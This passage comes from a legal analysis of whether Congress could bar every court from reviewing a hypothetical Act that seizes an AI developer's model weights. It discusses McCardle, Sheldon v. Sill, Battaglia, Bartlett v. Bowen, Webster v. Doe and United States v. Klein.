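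The main objection to plenary power is that an exception presupposes a rule, so the Constitution's grant of appellate jurisdiction would mean nothing if Congress could except everything. William Baude has proposed reading "exceptions" literally, so that Congress may remove any part of the Court's possible appellate jurisdiction, up to half. That limit would stop Congress from removing all of it, but it would not help the company in the hypothetical Act, because the company's case is a tiny fraction of the total.

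Henry Hart, Wechsler's frequent collaborator, gave a different answer in a 1953 article written as a dialogue. One speaker keeps asking how far Congress can go, and the other replies that exceptions must not "destroy the essential role of the Supreme Court in the constitutional plan". Asked for a case that supports this, the second speaker says there is none because Congress has never tried to destroy the Constitution.

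Hart's test is hard to apply, as his own questioner complains. A law that barred the justices from reviewing one statute about one company would leave nearly all of their work intact, so it is hard to say it would destroy their role. But if Congress added the same bar to every important law, the role would disappear gradually, and no single statute would have destroyed it.

Leonard Ratner made the test more definite. He argued that the Court's essential functions are to keep federal law uniform and supreme over state law, and that Congress therefore may not bar Supreme Court review in every case on a particular subject. Under his test, clause 5 would be unconstitutional regardless of how much other work the Court still had. The early history fits his argument poorly, though. Under the Judiciary Act of 1789, the justices could review a state court decision that held a federal law invalid,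 but not one that upheld the law. They could protect the supremacy of federal law but could not always make it uniform.

Tara Grove (2013) argues in *The Exceptions Clause as a Structural Safeguard* that Congress has mostly used the clause to help the Supreme Court. By the late nineteenth century, the justices had to decide more appeals than they could manage. In 1891, 1925 and 1988, Congress replaced mandatory appeals with certiorari so that the Court could concentrate on important or disputed questions of federal law. Politicians who liked the Court's decisions and politicians who disliked them both voted for these laws. Grove argues that they did so because both sides benefit from having someone settle what federal law means, even if they sometimes lose.

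In an earlier article, *The Structural Safeguards of Federal Jurisdiction*, Grove (2011) found that the Court's supporters in Congress had repeatedly blocked bills to strip its jurisdiction, even when in the minority. The record since the 1950s fits this. Members have introduced bills to keep cases about abortion, school prayer, busing and same-sex marriage from the justices, and none became law. But Grove's account is more useful for explaining why Congress rarely strips jurisdiction than for deciding a challenge to the hypothetical Act, because the political safeguards will already have failed by then.

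### What McCardle proves

*McCardle* is strong precedent that Congress can abolish a way of appealing to the Supreme Court, even while an appeal is pending and even for the obvious purpose of preventing a decision it fears. Chase's opinion would give little help to a company that challenged clause 5 by proving that Congress was afraid of losing.

Supporters of plenary power read the decision more broadly, relying on Chase's sweeping language about exceptions, which later justices have often repeated. In *The Francis Wright* (1882), for example, the Court said that Congress could keep "whole classes of cases" from it. But the law in that case stopped the justices only from reviewing findings of fact in shipping disputes, and they could still review questions of law. The Congressional Research Service observes that the Court's other early decisions upholding exceptions also left the Court able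 to reach constitutional questions, with one possible outlier from 1863 in which the prisoner was no longer in federal custody.

*McCardle* does not establish Hart's theory either. Chase mentioned the other route, but he did not write that the Constitution required one. In *Yerger* he described the Court's appellate power over habeas as "subject to exception and regulation by Congress", and he based the decision on his reading of two statutes. Grove lists *McCardle* as an early exception to her pattern and takes it to show that the political safeguards can fail when one party has two-thirds of both houses. Congress needed majorities of that size to override Johnson's veto, and a later Congress undid the result.

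The extent of Congress's power over appeals to the Supreme Court is still unsettled. Dorf (2018), in *Does the "Essential Role" Theory of Appellate Jurisdiction Survive Patchak v. Zinke?*, points out that the Court has never held that Congress has plenary power under Article III and has never adopted Hart's theory. In *Patchak v. Zinke* (2018), four justices endorsed the broad reading of *McCardle*, one short of a majority.

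Some members of Congress have thought the danger serious enough to justify amending the Constitution. In 1954, the Senate backed an amendment that would have guaranteed the Court's appellate jurisdiction in all constitutional cases, but the House did not vote on it. Burton, then a sitting justice, called the Exceptions Clause the Court's "Achilles' heel".

### Whether stripping the Court works

Epps and Trammell think both sides overestimate what jurisdiction stripping can achieve. They assume, for the sake of argument, that Congress has plenary power subject to external limits, but conclude that it usually could not use that power to get the policies it wants, at least not for long.

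One reason is that state courts would still decide the cases. If Congress disliked the Supreme Court's rulings against organized prayer in public schools and closed the federal courts to the subject, state judges would still have to follow the old rulings, and the justices could no longer overrule those rulings. Wechsler was confident in Congress's power, but he warned in 1965 that stripping jurisdiction might freeze the doctrines that provoked it. Congress also needs courts to enforce many of its programs, and when the government asks a court to enforce one, the other side can argue that the program is unconstitutional.

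The justices may also refuse to comply with a law that strips the Court's jurisdiction. Epps and Trammell make this point against Christopher Sprigman, who has argued that conservative justices invent constitutional rules to defeat laws they dislike, but also that they would have little power to resist a determined Congress. If the limits of Congress's power are as unclear as Sprigman says, a Court willing to invent other rules could easily invent one to defeat a jurisdiction-stripping law.

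The obvious counterexample is *McCardle*. The Court obeyed Congress and never issued a definitive ruling on military Reconstruction. Epps and Trammell concede that stripping can gain the government time, and they treat *McCardle* as a success of that kind. Stripping also gave the government time to fight inflation during the Second World War. They also think a jurisdiction bill can draw public attention to an issue and warn the justices that they are going too far, although neither effect is reliable.

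The concession about time matters a great deal for the hypothetical Act, because a government could copy a developer's model weights in days, while Reconstruction needed years of military government to take hold.

### Proposals in 2026

As the Supreme Court has become more conservative, interest in stripping its jurisdiction has shifted to the left. The most developed bill is the No Kings Act of 2024, a response to the Court's ruling that presidents have some immunity from prosecution. Its central feature, as Vladeck describes in *93. Jurisdiction-Stripping and the Supreme Court*, is to give the D.C. Circuit the final say on certain questions about presidential immunity and on the bill itself. Senator Chuck Schumer introduced it with 33 other Democrats, and it did not pass.

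Several law professors want Congress to go further, according to *Jurisdiction Stripping* (Donahue, 2026), written for Fix the Court, a group that campaigns for changes to the Supreme Court. Congress could pass court reforms and bar the justices from hearing constitutional challenges to them. Niko Bowie of Harvard has suggested that Congress could also require a supermajority or even a unanimous vote of the justices to strike down a federal law, which revives the idea the House passed in 1868. Ryan Doerfler, also at Harvard, argues that Congress is better suited than the Court to judge whether its laws are constitutional, because voters can remove its members. Leah Litman of the University of Michigan supports stripping but thinks Congress should first repair its own democratic failings, beginning with partisan gerrymandering.

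Critics answer that courts protect minorities whom elected majorities may want to harm. They also doubt that voters would gain much power. Donahue notes that in 2021 President Biden's commission on the Supreme Court was skeptical that stripping jurisdiction from that court alone would make the judiciary more democratic, because the power would pass to lower-court judges rather than to Congress.

Others want Congress to pressure the Court without necessarily removing its cases. Vladeck (2026), in *225. How Congress Used to Leverage the Court*, argues that for most of American history the justices expected Congress to use its powers over them, and that they have become unaccountable because Congress stopped doing so. In 2023, Justice Alito said that Congress has no constitutional authority to regulate the Court. Vladeck calls this "literally incorrect", and the Exceptions Clause alone disproves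 it.

In July 2026, before the midterm elections, both parties had grievances with the Supreme Court, but analysts expected Congress to do nothing about them, according to Roll Call's *In Congress, a bipartisan annoyance with the Supreme Court* (2026). Republicans objected to a decision protecting birthright citizenship, and Democrats objected to one that let the president fire the heads of independent agencies. The article listed an ethics code, more justices and 18-year terms as ideas under discussion among Democrats.

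### A clause 5 that closes only the Supreme Court

Suppose the drafters of the hypothetical Act replaced clause 5 with a narrower provision that barred the Supreme Court from reviewing any decision about the Act, whether by appeal, certiorari or any other writ. They would include "any other writ" because of *Yerger* and *Felker*. All other courts could still hear cases about the Act.

This version is much easier to defend. The company would get a hearing before a federal judge with life tenure and then an appeal to a panel of three more. It would have a weak due process claim, because the Constitution does not give every litigant a right to be heard by the Supreme Court, and the justices already refuse most petitions they receive. Since the external limits would mostly not apply, the dispute would depend on Article III. Wechsler and Gunther would uphold the clause, Ratner would strike it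 down, and Hart's test could support either result.

The justices would probably decide that dispute themselves, since the Court determines its own jurisdiction. The Congressional Research Service expects that the Court would almost certainly have the last word on such a law, even if the law tried to forbid review. Henry Monaghan, who argued Felker's case in 1996, predicted in 2019 that a majority would strike down a law if a substantial purpose was to keep a properly presented constitutional question from the Court. That is a reasonable guess about how judges behave when Congress threatens their position, but *McCardle* contradicts him on whether purpose matters, and the government would have a respectable chance of winning.

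If Congress can bar Supreme Court review of the Act, it might regret doing so. The company could sue in California, a shareholder in Texas and an engineer in New York, and a different court of appeals would have the final say in each case. If one held that the Act was valid and another that it was not, no court could resolve the conflict. Two courts have already issued opposite rulings in Anthropic's two lawsuits, which concern largely the same events, but the Supreme Court can still review those cases.

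The government would also face more risk than its opponents. Each new plaintiff could try a different court, and a single final order to return the weights to the company would defeat the Act's main purpose. Today the government would ask the justices to suspend such an order within days. Under the milder clause it could turn only to the full court of appeals, whose judges might agree with the panel. Existing Supreme Court precedents on property and compensation would still bind all of these courts, and the justices could not narrow them in the government's favor.

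Congress could avoid the conflicts by sending every challenge to the D.C. Circuit and making its judgment final, as the No Kings Act would have done. But the whole Act would then depend on one court's decision, and the government could not appeal if it lost.

Another gap remains because Congress cannot take away the Court's original jurisdiction over cases in which a State is a party. If California's pension funds owned shares in the developer, the State might try to sue the Director in the Supreme Court. The suit would be unlikely to succeed, because the Court uses this jurisdiction sparingly (it turned Mississippi and Georgia away in 1867) and the State would also have to overcome clause 6 on sovereign immunity.

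The milder clause therefore helps the government only if it expects to do better in the courts of appeals than in the Supreme Court. If it expects to lose in both, it has to strip the lower courts of jurisdiction as well.

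## Whether Congress could close every court

Clause 5 of the hypothetical Act closes the Supreme Court, the lower federal courts, and the courts of all fifty States. Congress's power is clearest over the lower federal courts. A law that closes every court also raises a due process problem that a narrower law might avoid.

### The lower federal courts

The bargain of 1787, which lawyers call the Madisonian Compromise, left Congress free to create no lower federal courts at all. Dorf (2018), in *Congressional Power to Strip State Courts of Jurisdiction*, notes that Congress has acted since 1789 on the view that the courts it does create don't automatically receive any minimum of the jurisdiction listed in Article III. The paper also mentions the opposite reading, which one could support by arguing that the compromise gave Congress an all-or-nothing choice. Congress's practice began with the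 first Judiciary Act, which gave the new courts no general power to hear cases arising under federal law. They did not get that power permanently until 1875, and before then a person with a constitutional complaint often had to start in a state court.

The Supreme Court approved Congress's view in a dispute over a mortgage. In 1838 Thomas Sheldon of Michigan gave the president of the Bank of Michigan a bond secured on land. Two months later the bank transferred it to William Sill of New York. Article III covers disputes between citizens of different States, so Sill sued in the federal circuit court in Michigan. But the 1789 Act barred suits on most transferred debts unless the original creditor could have sued in the same court. According to Oxford University Press' *Sheldon v. Sill*, the rule was meant to stop creditors from getting into federal court by assigning a local debt to an agent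 in another State. Sill's lawyer answered that Congress may create courts, but the Constitution gives them their powers. The lawyer argued that if Congress could not add to those powers, as *Marbury* held, it should not be able to take them away either.

In *Sheldon v. Sill* (1850), Justice Grier wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that Congress could "withhold from any court of its creation" any of the cases that Article III lists. He reasoned that if Congress did not decide what each lower federal court may hear, every one of them would have to exercise all the judicial power that the Constitution does not give to the Supreme Court. He wrote that nobody had ever asserted this and nobody could reasonably defend it.

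Later decisions have repeated this rule many times. In 1932, for example, Congress took away most of the federal courts' power to issue injunctions in labor disputes. When an employer objected, the Court said in 1938 that there could be "no question" of Congress's power to do so, according to Justia's constitutional annotation *Power of Congress to Control The Federal Courts*.

Still, *Sheldon* is a better precedent for closing federal courts than for closing every court. Sill wanted to collect an ordinary debt and could still sue in Michigan's courts, and no one had violated his constitutional rights. *Cary v. Curtis* (1845) came closer to the question of whether Congress could close every court. Congress had made the Treasury secretary's decision final in certain disputes over import duties, and the Court held that an importer could no longer sue the customs collector for a refund. Justices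 Story and McLean dissented, arguing that interpreting the law in every dispute is the essence of judicial power. But the majority said it was not deciding whether the importer had lost every right to sue.

The government would add that the hypothetical Act concerns national security. Justice O'Connor accepted a similar argument in *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court case about the dismissed CIA technician. Whatever the limits on Congress in other contexts, she had "no doubt" that it could close the lower federal courts to constitutional claims about CIA dismissals, because the agency's work lies at the core of the president's power over foreign relations. No other justice joined her opinion. Taking a private company's shares is also quite different from deciding which CIA employees to trust, though the government could make a better national security case for taking the model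 weights.

The external limit on sorting litigants by race or religion also applies to these courts, but clause 5 does not sort litigants that way. A judge would probably uphold clause 5 if it closed only the lower federal courts and left the state courts open, with review by the Supreme Court.

### State courts as a fallback

Defenders of jurisdiction stripping often reply that state courts would remain open if Congress closed the federal ones. In *Testa v. Katt* (1947), the Supreme Court held that state courts may not refuse a federal claim if they would hear the same kind of claim under state law. The reply works well when the complaint is about a state law or a private employer, but much less well when the defendant is a federal official.

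In *Tarble's Case* (1872), the Supreme Court held that only federal courts and judges may decide whether the United States is holding someone lawfully. Edward Tarble had joined the army under a false name while still a minor, and his father asked a Wisconsin court official for a writ of habeas corpus. State judges had been ruling on such petitions from people in federal custody for some eighty years, and Wisconsin ordered the army to release Tarble. The Supreme Court reversed that order. Under its ruling, if Congress closed the federal courts, the engineers held under clause 3 could not simply ask a state judge in Sacramento to release them.

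The company would face an obstacle in *McClung v. Silliman* (1821), in which a man asked Ohio's courts to order the official in charge of a federal land office to issue him title papers. The Supreme Court held that a state court could not issue a writ of mandamus, an order to perform an official duty, to a federal officer. The Court has not been perfectly consistent about this rule. Dorf points to a 1919 case in which it considered such an order on the merits before refusing it. The Court has also never settled whether a state court may issue an injunction to stop a federal officer from acting, which is the order the company would most want. State courts did hear some nineteenth-century suits against federal officers for damages or for the return of goods. The company might recover its computers through such a suit, but it could not restore the secrecy of weights the Director had already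 copied.

The Director could also move the case to a federal district court, because federal law lets federal officers transfer, or "remove," suits brought against them in state court over official acts. Justice Scalia observed in his *Webster* dissent that if a law closed the district courts only to suits filed there, the same judges might still have to hear the same claim when an official removed it from state court. It would be strange for Congress to want that. Under a version of clause 5 that closed only the federal courts, a district judge who received the company's case would probably have to send it back. The company would have lost some months and would still be before a state judge whose power over the Director is doubtful.

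So a bar limited to the federal courts could leave the company with only a state court that can grant little relief. It is uncertain how the Supreme Court would respond. It might decide that *Tarble's Case* and *McClung* rest on the assumption that a federal court is open, and that state judges regain their power over federal officials if Congress closes the federal courts. It might equally decide that Congress must leave open a court that can issue an effective order.

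### Which power Congress would use

Clause 5 closes the state courts too. Congress has only the powers the Constitution gives it, and its power to create lower federal courts does not obviously include a power to close courts the States created. Dorf found that the large literature on jurisdiction stripping had almost entirely overlooked this problem.

Congress can clearly send all patent cases to federal court, because it is taking them from the state courts in order to use the federal courts it created. Dorf argues that Congress may also close every court to claims that someone broke a federal statute. Since it need not have passed the statute at all, he reasons, it may pass one that nobody can enforce. His example is *Marbury*, where the Court declared that William Marbury had a right to his commission as a justice of the peace, and to a remedy, without asking whether any court could hear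 him. The example is weaker than it looks, because the Court held in 1838 that the federal circuit court in Washington had the power to issue the kind of order Marbury sought. If Dorf is right, clause 5 is probably constitutional when it bars a claim that the Director misread the Act.

Constitutional challenges to a federal statute are harder. If Congress regulates an industry under its power over interstate commerce and worries that hostile or inexpert state judges will strike the regulations down, it could close the state courts to those challenges and leave the federal courts open. Dorf thinks the commerce power plainly supports this, because it protects the regulations from interference. If protecting the regulations from state judges is an exercise of the commerce power, it remains one when Congress also closes the federal courts. Congress therefore closes the state courts under whatever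 power authorized the main statute.

Dorf considers an objection based on public parks. A city may refuse a permit for a rally in one park if it offers another, but it may not close both. Similarly, Congress might be able to close the state courts only while the federal courts stay open. Dorf accepts that this is possible, but the city has to leave a park open because people have a right to speak. A duty to leave a court open would likewise have to come from a right to a court, or from some general principle about keeping the government within the law. That duty would limit how Congress uses its power, but would not show that Congress lacks it.

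He reaches a different answer for challenges to state laws. If Congress barred every court from hearing a constitutional challenge to a State's abortion or gun law, the bar would not protect any federal regulation, so no federal power would authorize it. That conclusion matters for many bills proposed in Congress, but it does not help the AI developer, who is challenging an Act of Congress. The government would defend clause 5 as a way to protect a seizure that Congress ordered under its commerce or defense powers.

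Dorf's argument does help the company in a smaller way. If clause 5 depends on the rest of the Act for its authority, a state judge cannot apply it without first deciding whether Congress had the power to seize the company. Separately, state judges have to obey a federal statute only if it is consistent with the Constitution. A California judge who received the government's motion to dismiss would therefore have two reasons to examine the Act before obeying clause 5, though the judge might find nothing wrong with the Act.

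### The argument for an open court

The company's main argument is that the Constitution entitles it to a court somewhere. The argument has four premises.

1. The Constitution limits what Congress may do to private people, and those limits are law that judges apply.
2. People whom the government coerces are entitled to have an independent court decide whether it kept within those limits.
3. No agency or board can take the place of that court.
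4. A statute that closes every court is therefore invalid, and a judge may disregard it even though it claims to take away the judge's own power.

*Marbury* established the first premise, and clause 5 does not contradict it. The Fifth Amendment still binds the Director under the Act, but nobody can ask a judge to apply it. The entitlement to an independent court is much more controversial. Its defenders have looked for a basis for it in Article III and in the guarantee of due process.

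### Story and Amar on Article III

Justice Joseph Story made the Article III argument in *Martin v. Hunter's Lessee* (1816). The Supreme Court had ruled on a title to land in Virginia, and Virginia's highest court refused to obey. Its judges unanimously held that the Constitution gave the Supreme Court no appellate power over them, and that the part of the 1789 Act granting that power was invalid. Story's opinion rejected this and also made a broader claim. Article III says that the judicial power "shall be vested" in federal courts, and Story read "shall" as an order to Congress to place all of that power in some federal court, either at trial or on appeal. He reasoned that if Congress could leave out one kind of case, it could leave out all of them.

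If Story was right, clause 5 is invalid, because the company's case arises under the Constitution and no federal court could hear it. But the Court did not need this claim to decide *Martin*. Congress had given the justices power to review the Virginia judgment, and the question was whether the Constitution allowed this. Story's view also conflicts with Congress's practice since 1789 and with the holding in *Sheldon*. Sill's dispute was on the Article III list, but no federal court would hear it if the debt was too small for an appeal or the case raised no federal question.

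Akhil Amar, a law professor at Yale, has revised Story's argument to meet this objection. Article III lists nine kinds of case. It extends the judicial power to "all" cases of the first three kinds, which are cases arising under federal law, cases affecting ambassadors and cases about shipping. It omits "all" for the other six kinds, which include disputes between citizens of different States, and calls them "Controversies". Amar infers that there are two tiers. Under his reading, Congress must let some federal court have the last word in every case of the first three kinds, but it may exclude any of the other six from the federal courts. *Sheldon* is consistent with this reading because Sill's suit belonged to the lower tier.

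Amar's reading would protect the company better than any other theory. It covers every constitutional claim, so the company could argue both that the Act is a bill of attainder and that it takes property without compensation. It also requires a federal judge, which avoids the weakness of the state courts. But it depends heavily on one word, and the first Congress does not seem to have noticed the distinction Amar draws from it. The 1789 Act left gaps in Supreme Court review, so some cases under federal law never reached any federal court. Those gaps also count against Ratner's theory. Amar maintains that the 1789 Act supports his theory overall. The Supreme Court has not adopted his theory, and a district judge would be taking a risk by relying on it alone.

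### Hart, Battaglia and Bartlett

Henry Hart doubted that Article III guarantees an ordinary litigant a federal court. In his 1953 dialogue, he argued that Congress may provide some other procedure instead, and that any objection to the adequacy of that procedure must rest on another part of the Constitution, such as the Due Process Clause. State courts therefore mattered to Hart, who expected their judges to enforce the Constitution if Congress closed the federal courts.

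Hart also thought that Congress has more freedom to deny a court to people who want something from the government, such as a pension or a contract payment, than to people whom the government is coercing. He expressly included in the second group those whom it coerces without going to court first. The company and its engineers fit that description closely, because the Director would take the weights and hold the staff without asking any judge.

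One appeals court had already applied a similar principle. In 1946 the Supreme Court interpreted the federal wage law to require pay for time workers spent walking to their stations and preparing for work. Employees across the country sued for back pay. Congress feared that the suits would ruin many employers, so in the Portal-to-Portal Act of 1947 it cancelled most of the claims. The section that cancelled them also barred any court "of the United States, of any State, Territory, or possession" from hearing a suit to enforce them.

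General Motors workers whose suits were pending in western New York argued that the Act took their property. Several federal trial judges elsewhere had avoided such arguments by holding that Congress can limit jurisdiction as it pleases. In *Battaglia v. General Motors Corp.* (1948), Judge Harrie Chase rejected that reasoning for the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. He wrote that Congress may restrict jurisdiction, but not to deprive people of property without due process or take it without just compensation. If the Act's cancellation of the workers' claims was unconstitutional, its limit on jurisdiction would be too.

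The court therefore had to examine the cancellation, and it upheld it. If the workers' claims came only from a statute, Congress could repeal them before final judgment. If the claims had become part of the workers' contracts, those contracts were still subject to Congress's power over commerce. Because the workers lost, the limit the court had announced on Congress's power made no difference to the result. Lawyers call such a statement dicta, and it does not bind later courts. Dorf treats the *Battaglia* statement as dicta, which seems right, although the court did decline to dismiss the suits on jurisdiction alone.

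*Battaglia* is nevertheless the closest precedent for clause 5, and it supports the judge's right to disregard a limit on jurisdiction. Judge Chase began from the rule that a court must determine whether it has jurisdiction. The limit was valid only if the cancellation was, so he had to decide whether the cancellation was constitutional to find out whether he could decide the case. A judge could treat clauses 1 and 5 the same way. The AI developer would also have a much better claim than the General Motors workers, because it already owns its weights and computers, while the workers had hoped to collect money under a law that Congress then changed.

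Dorf describes the 1947 Act as forbidding constitutional challenges, but its text closed the courts to the wage suits themselves and did not mention the Constitution. Clause 5 does, so the government could say that Congress has now made a deliberate choice that the 1947 Congress never faced. The company would answer that this makes clause 5 worse.

The other leading case arose from a $286 bill. Josephine Neuman, a Christian Scientist, received nursing care in a Christian Science home and then in an ordinary one. Medicare paid for the first but not the second, because the statute did not allow both during the same illness. After Neuman's death, her sister Mary Bartlett argued that this rule penalized Neuman's religion. The statute allowed no court review of claims under $1,000, and the official in charge of Medicare had no authority to declare a statute unconstitutional, so no one could rule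 on Bartlett's argument.

Edwards and Wright (1987), in *Bartlett v. Bowen*, held for the D.C. Circuit that Congress had not meant the $1,000 rule to cover challenges to the Medicare statute itself. They did not need to go further, but they also answered Judge Robert Bork's dissent, which argued that Congress could bar Bartlett's suit completely. They wrote that closing every forum to a constitutional claim would clearly violate due process and would also breach the separation of powers, because Congress would be judging its own laws. Under Bork's theory, they argued, no court could strike down a hypothetical welfare law that paid benefits only to white people and barred all judicial review.

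This is the fullest judicial statement of the company's argument, and it supports the premise that an agency cannot replace a court. The board in clause 4 would be in the same position as the Medicare official, able to set a price but not to decide whether the seizure was constitutional. However, the two judges admitted that their reading of the statute should have given them "no occasion" to consider what the Constitution required, so this too is dicta. The same court had been more cautious ten years earlier in *Ralpho v. Bell* (OpenJurist). A federal claims commission complained that the judges had made it impossible to withdraw due process claims from review. The judges denied this and said they had only interpreted the statute.

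Bork's dissent was also narrower than the majority suggested. He relied on sovereign immunity and on the fact that Bartlett was asking for a benefit. He left open what Congress could do when the government or a private party goes to court to enforce the law against someone, and he noted that immunity has never applied when the government enforces the law. A government lawyer could quote the dissent against the owners' demand for money, but it would be little help in defending the Director's power over the engineers.

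### Scalia's reply

The strongest judicial reply to this argument is Justice Scalia's dissent in *Webster*. Scalia argued that the majority's warning of a "serious constitutional question" could not rest on a general rule that courts must remedy every violation of the Constitution, because the Constitution itself contains exceptions. Each house of Congress judges the elections of its own members, so a candidate who says that someone stole a House seat cannot take that claim to court. Members also cannot be questioned elsewhere about what they say in debate.

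Judges have added other exceptions. They refuse to decide "political questions", which the Constitution leaves to Congress or the president. Sovereign immunity can also keep constitutional claims out of court. Scalia thought nobody would suggest that, without the Tucker Act, courts could order the Treasury to pay for seized property. And a judge may refuse an injunction that would harm the public interest, even when the plaintiff has no other remedy. Scalia wrote that members of Congress and executive officials swear to uphold the Constitution just as judges do, and that sometimes they have to keep that oath without review.

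Scalia then considered a more modest theory, that courts cannot hear some constitutional claims but Congress may not add to those claims. He was skeptical of this too. In his view, courts would surely not hear a secretary of state's claim to have been dismissed because the president disliked the secretary's religion. He saw no fixed constitutional line between that job and lower ones, and no reason Congress should not help draw one.

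The dissent defeats any argument by the company that every constitutional wrong must have a court to hear it. Richard Fallon and Daniel Meltzer, two Harvard professors who favored strong judicial remedies, conceded much the same point in 1991 when they concluded that existing immunity rules leave some victims without an effective remedy. But they also argued that the Constitution requires a general system of remedies good enough "to keep government within the bounds of law". Scalia's examples do not refute that weaker claim. Most concern the government's internal affairs, its own employees or its own money. None involved Congress ordering officials to take a private company's property and detain its staff, and then forbidding every judge to ask whether the order was lawful.

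Scalia did not quite say that Congress could do this, either. He noted that Doe's case involved only the district courts. If the Constitution protects constitutional claims at all, he wrote, it protects them "at most" in the state courts and in the Supreme Court on appeal from them. He argued against even that much protection, but the case did not require an answer, and the six justices who joined the warning he was attacking did not give one.

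There is thus little case law on either side. In 1986, the Court repeated with approval Gerald Gunther's statement that "all agree" Congress cannot bar all remedies for constitutional rights, but only in a footnote to *Michigan Academy*. The statement is a useful concession because Gunther defended plenary power. *Bartlett* observed that the Supreme Court had never held that Congress could shut out all review of a statute's constitutionality. According to Dorf, as of 2018 the Supreme Court had also never directly addressed the limit that the Second Circuit described in *Battaglia*.

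### Which claims, and in which court

If a judge did have to decide, clause 5 would probably fail as applied to the company's claims that the Act takes its property without compensation or due process. The court in *Battaglia* named exactly those claims, the court in *Bartlett* gave a full argument, and Hart's distinction between coercion and benefits favors the company. The case against clause 5 is weaker for the company's other constitutional claims. Some scholars, notably Laurence Tribe of Harvard, have argued that closing the courts to claims about a particular right violates that right, whatever it is. But Tribe relied partly on an analogy to equal protection decisions that, as Dorf notes, the Supreme Court has since all but abandoned. The company might therefore have to bring a bill of attainder claim together with its property claims to have it heard.

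The government could then argue, as a fallback, that due process requires only one open court and that the judge should preserve as much of clause 5 as possible. It would say that because Congress may close the lower federal courts when a state court is available, the judge should reopen the state courts and dismiss the case. The company would then have only a state court, which may lack the power to stop the Director.

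A federal judge would have good reason to refuse. Congress wanted no court to interfere with the seizure, but if it had to accept one, it would hardly have chosen fifty state systems over the federal courts. Federal judges know federal law better, and Congress has often moved cases away from state judges to protect national policies from local hostility. It would be more sensible for the judge to strike out the whole bar for these claims. The judge would then have jurisdiction under the general statute that lets district courts hear cases arising under the Constitution, which would still be in force.

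## Laws that tell a court how to decide

If Congress must leave some court open, it could still try to control what that court decides. It might dictate the outcome by statute, or let a judge hear a case only until it becomes clear that the government is losing. Congress tried something close to both in 1870, and the Supreme Court refused to comply.

### The cotton claims

In March 1863, during the Civil War, Congress told the Treasury to collect abandoned and captured property in the rebel States, much of it cotton, sell it and keep the proceeds. Owners had until two years after the rebellion ended to claim the money in the Court of Claims, which heard claims against the United States. They had to prove that they had owned the property and had "never given any aid or comfort" to the rebellion.

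That December, President Lincoln offered a full pardon to most of the people who had joined the rebellion, if they swore an oath of loyalty and kept it. The pardon restored their property rights, except in slaves. V. F. Wilson took the oath in February 1864. He needed the pardon because he had guaranteed the official bonds of several Confederate officers, which counted as helping the rebellion. Treasury agents had taken and sold his cotton. Wilson died in 1865, and Klein, the administrator of his estate, sued for the proceeds. According to the Supreme Court report of *United States v. Klein* (1872), the Court of Claims awarded Klein $125,300 in May 1869, and the government appealed.

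While that appeal was waiting, the justices decided a nearly identical case, *United States v. Padelford*. Edward Padelford, a bank director in Savannah, had opposed the rebellion as far as he thought safe, but he had signed three bonds for friends who ran supplies for the Confederate army. He took Lincoln's oath in January 1865, after the Union army captured the city, and the army later seized his cotton. The justices held that signing the bonds was aid and comfort, even if done out of friendship, so he would have lost under the words of the 1863 law. But they also held that a pardon was "a complete substitute" for proof of loyalty, and Padelford kept his award of $123,138.

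The Court announced that decision on April 30, 1870. Congress was then working on a bill that included $100,000 to pay judgments of the Court of Claims, and it attached a condition, called a proviso, to the money. The proviso became law on July 12 and did three things.

- Claimants could no longer use a pardon as evidence of loyalty.
- If a claimant had accepted a pardon that described some act of rebellion, and had not denied the act in writing, the Court of Claims had to treat the pardon as conclusive proof of disloyalty. Its jurisdiction then ended, and it had to dismiss the suit.
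- If a claimant had already won by relying on a pardon, the Supreme Court had to dismiss the case for want of jurisdiction.

A pardon could therefore be used to prove that a claimant had committed the offense, but not that he had been forgiven. Klein fell under the rule for claimants who had already won, and the attorney general asked the justices to send his case back with an order to dismiss it. Dismissing only the appeal would have left Klein with his $125,300, because the government had brought the appeal. The government argued that nobody can sue the United States without its consent, so Congress may set any terms for such suits. It added that legislatures have always controlled the rules of evidence.

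### Why the Court refused to dismiss

Chief Justice Chase, who had written the *McCardle* opinion three years earlier, began by conceding that Congress had "complete control" over the existence of the Court of Claims and could deny appeals from it. He also conceded that the Supreme Court would have had to obey the proviso if it had simply ended appeals in a particular class of cases.

But the proviso withdrew jurisdiction only "as a means to an end". The justices had to keep the case long enough to find out whether the claimant had won because of a pardon, and if so, they had to give it up. Chase wrote that they would lose jurisdiction "because and only because" the right decision was against the government, and that complying would mean "allowing one party to the controversy to decide it in its own favor". He had refused to look into Congress's motives in *McCardle*, and he did not need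 to here because the purpose was plain from the proviso itself.

Chase also had to explain an awkward precedent from the 1850s, when the Court ordered the removal of a bridge at Wheeling that obstructed traffic on the Ohio River. Congress then made the bridge lawful, and the Court declined to enforce its order. Chase said that Congress had created new circumstances in that case and left the judges to apply their ordinary rules to them. The 1870 proviso created no new circumstances and required the judges to treat a piece of evidence as proving the opposite of what they thought it proved.

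This distinction is less clear than Chase suggested. The government could fairly have replied that Congress had changed the law, since a pardon had previously replaced proof of loyalty and no longer did. Chase's other objection avoids that problem. The Constitution gives the president alone the power to pardon, and Congress could not alter a pardon's effect "any more than the executive can change a law". The Court denied the government's motion and affirmed Klein's award. Chase added that Congress must have passed the proviso inadvertently.

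Justice Miller dissented, joined by Justice Bradley, but they agreed that the proviso was unconstitutional so far as it told courts what effect a pardon should have. They would have rejected Klein's claim because they read the 1863 law as making the government a trustee only for loyal owners. In their view, once the Treasury had sold a disloyal owner's cotton, the money belonged to the United States, and a later pardon could not give it back. Miller correctly pointed out that Padelford had taken the oath before the army seized his cotton, but the *Padelford* opinion, which Miller had agreed with, included a remark that the government would have owed Padelford the cotton even if the seizure had come first.

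### Three readings of Klein

The Congressional Research Service reports that no law about federal jurisdiction appears to have been struck down under the precise rule of *Klein* since 1872. Howard Wasserman, a law professor, suggests that Congress seldom writes a law as blatant as the one in *Klein*. As a result, the Court has rarely had to say which of Chase's arguments mattered most, and there are at least three ways to read the case.

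Most scholars read *United States v. Klein* to mean that Congress can change the law that judges apply, even in a pending case, but cannot leave the law unchanged and tell judges who wins or what the facts are. This reading fits most later decisions, but it may not restrain Congress much, because a careful drafter can nearly always present a desired result as a change in the law.

A second group of scholars reads *Klein* to mean that Congress may not use its power over jurisdiction to defeat another part of the Constitution, in that case the pardon power. This reading covers fewer laws, but Congress cannot escape it by redrafting, because no statute can amend the Constitution. The two dissenters in *Klein* also accepted this part of the decision. The Second Circuit reasoned similarly in *Battaglia*, the 1948 back-pay case, when it said that a limit on jurisdiction could not protect an unconstitutional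 taking, although it found no such taking. In *Patchak*, four justices relied partly on the pardon power to explain why *Klein* did not control.

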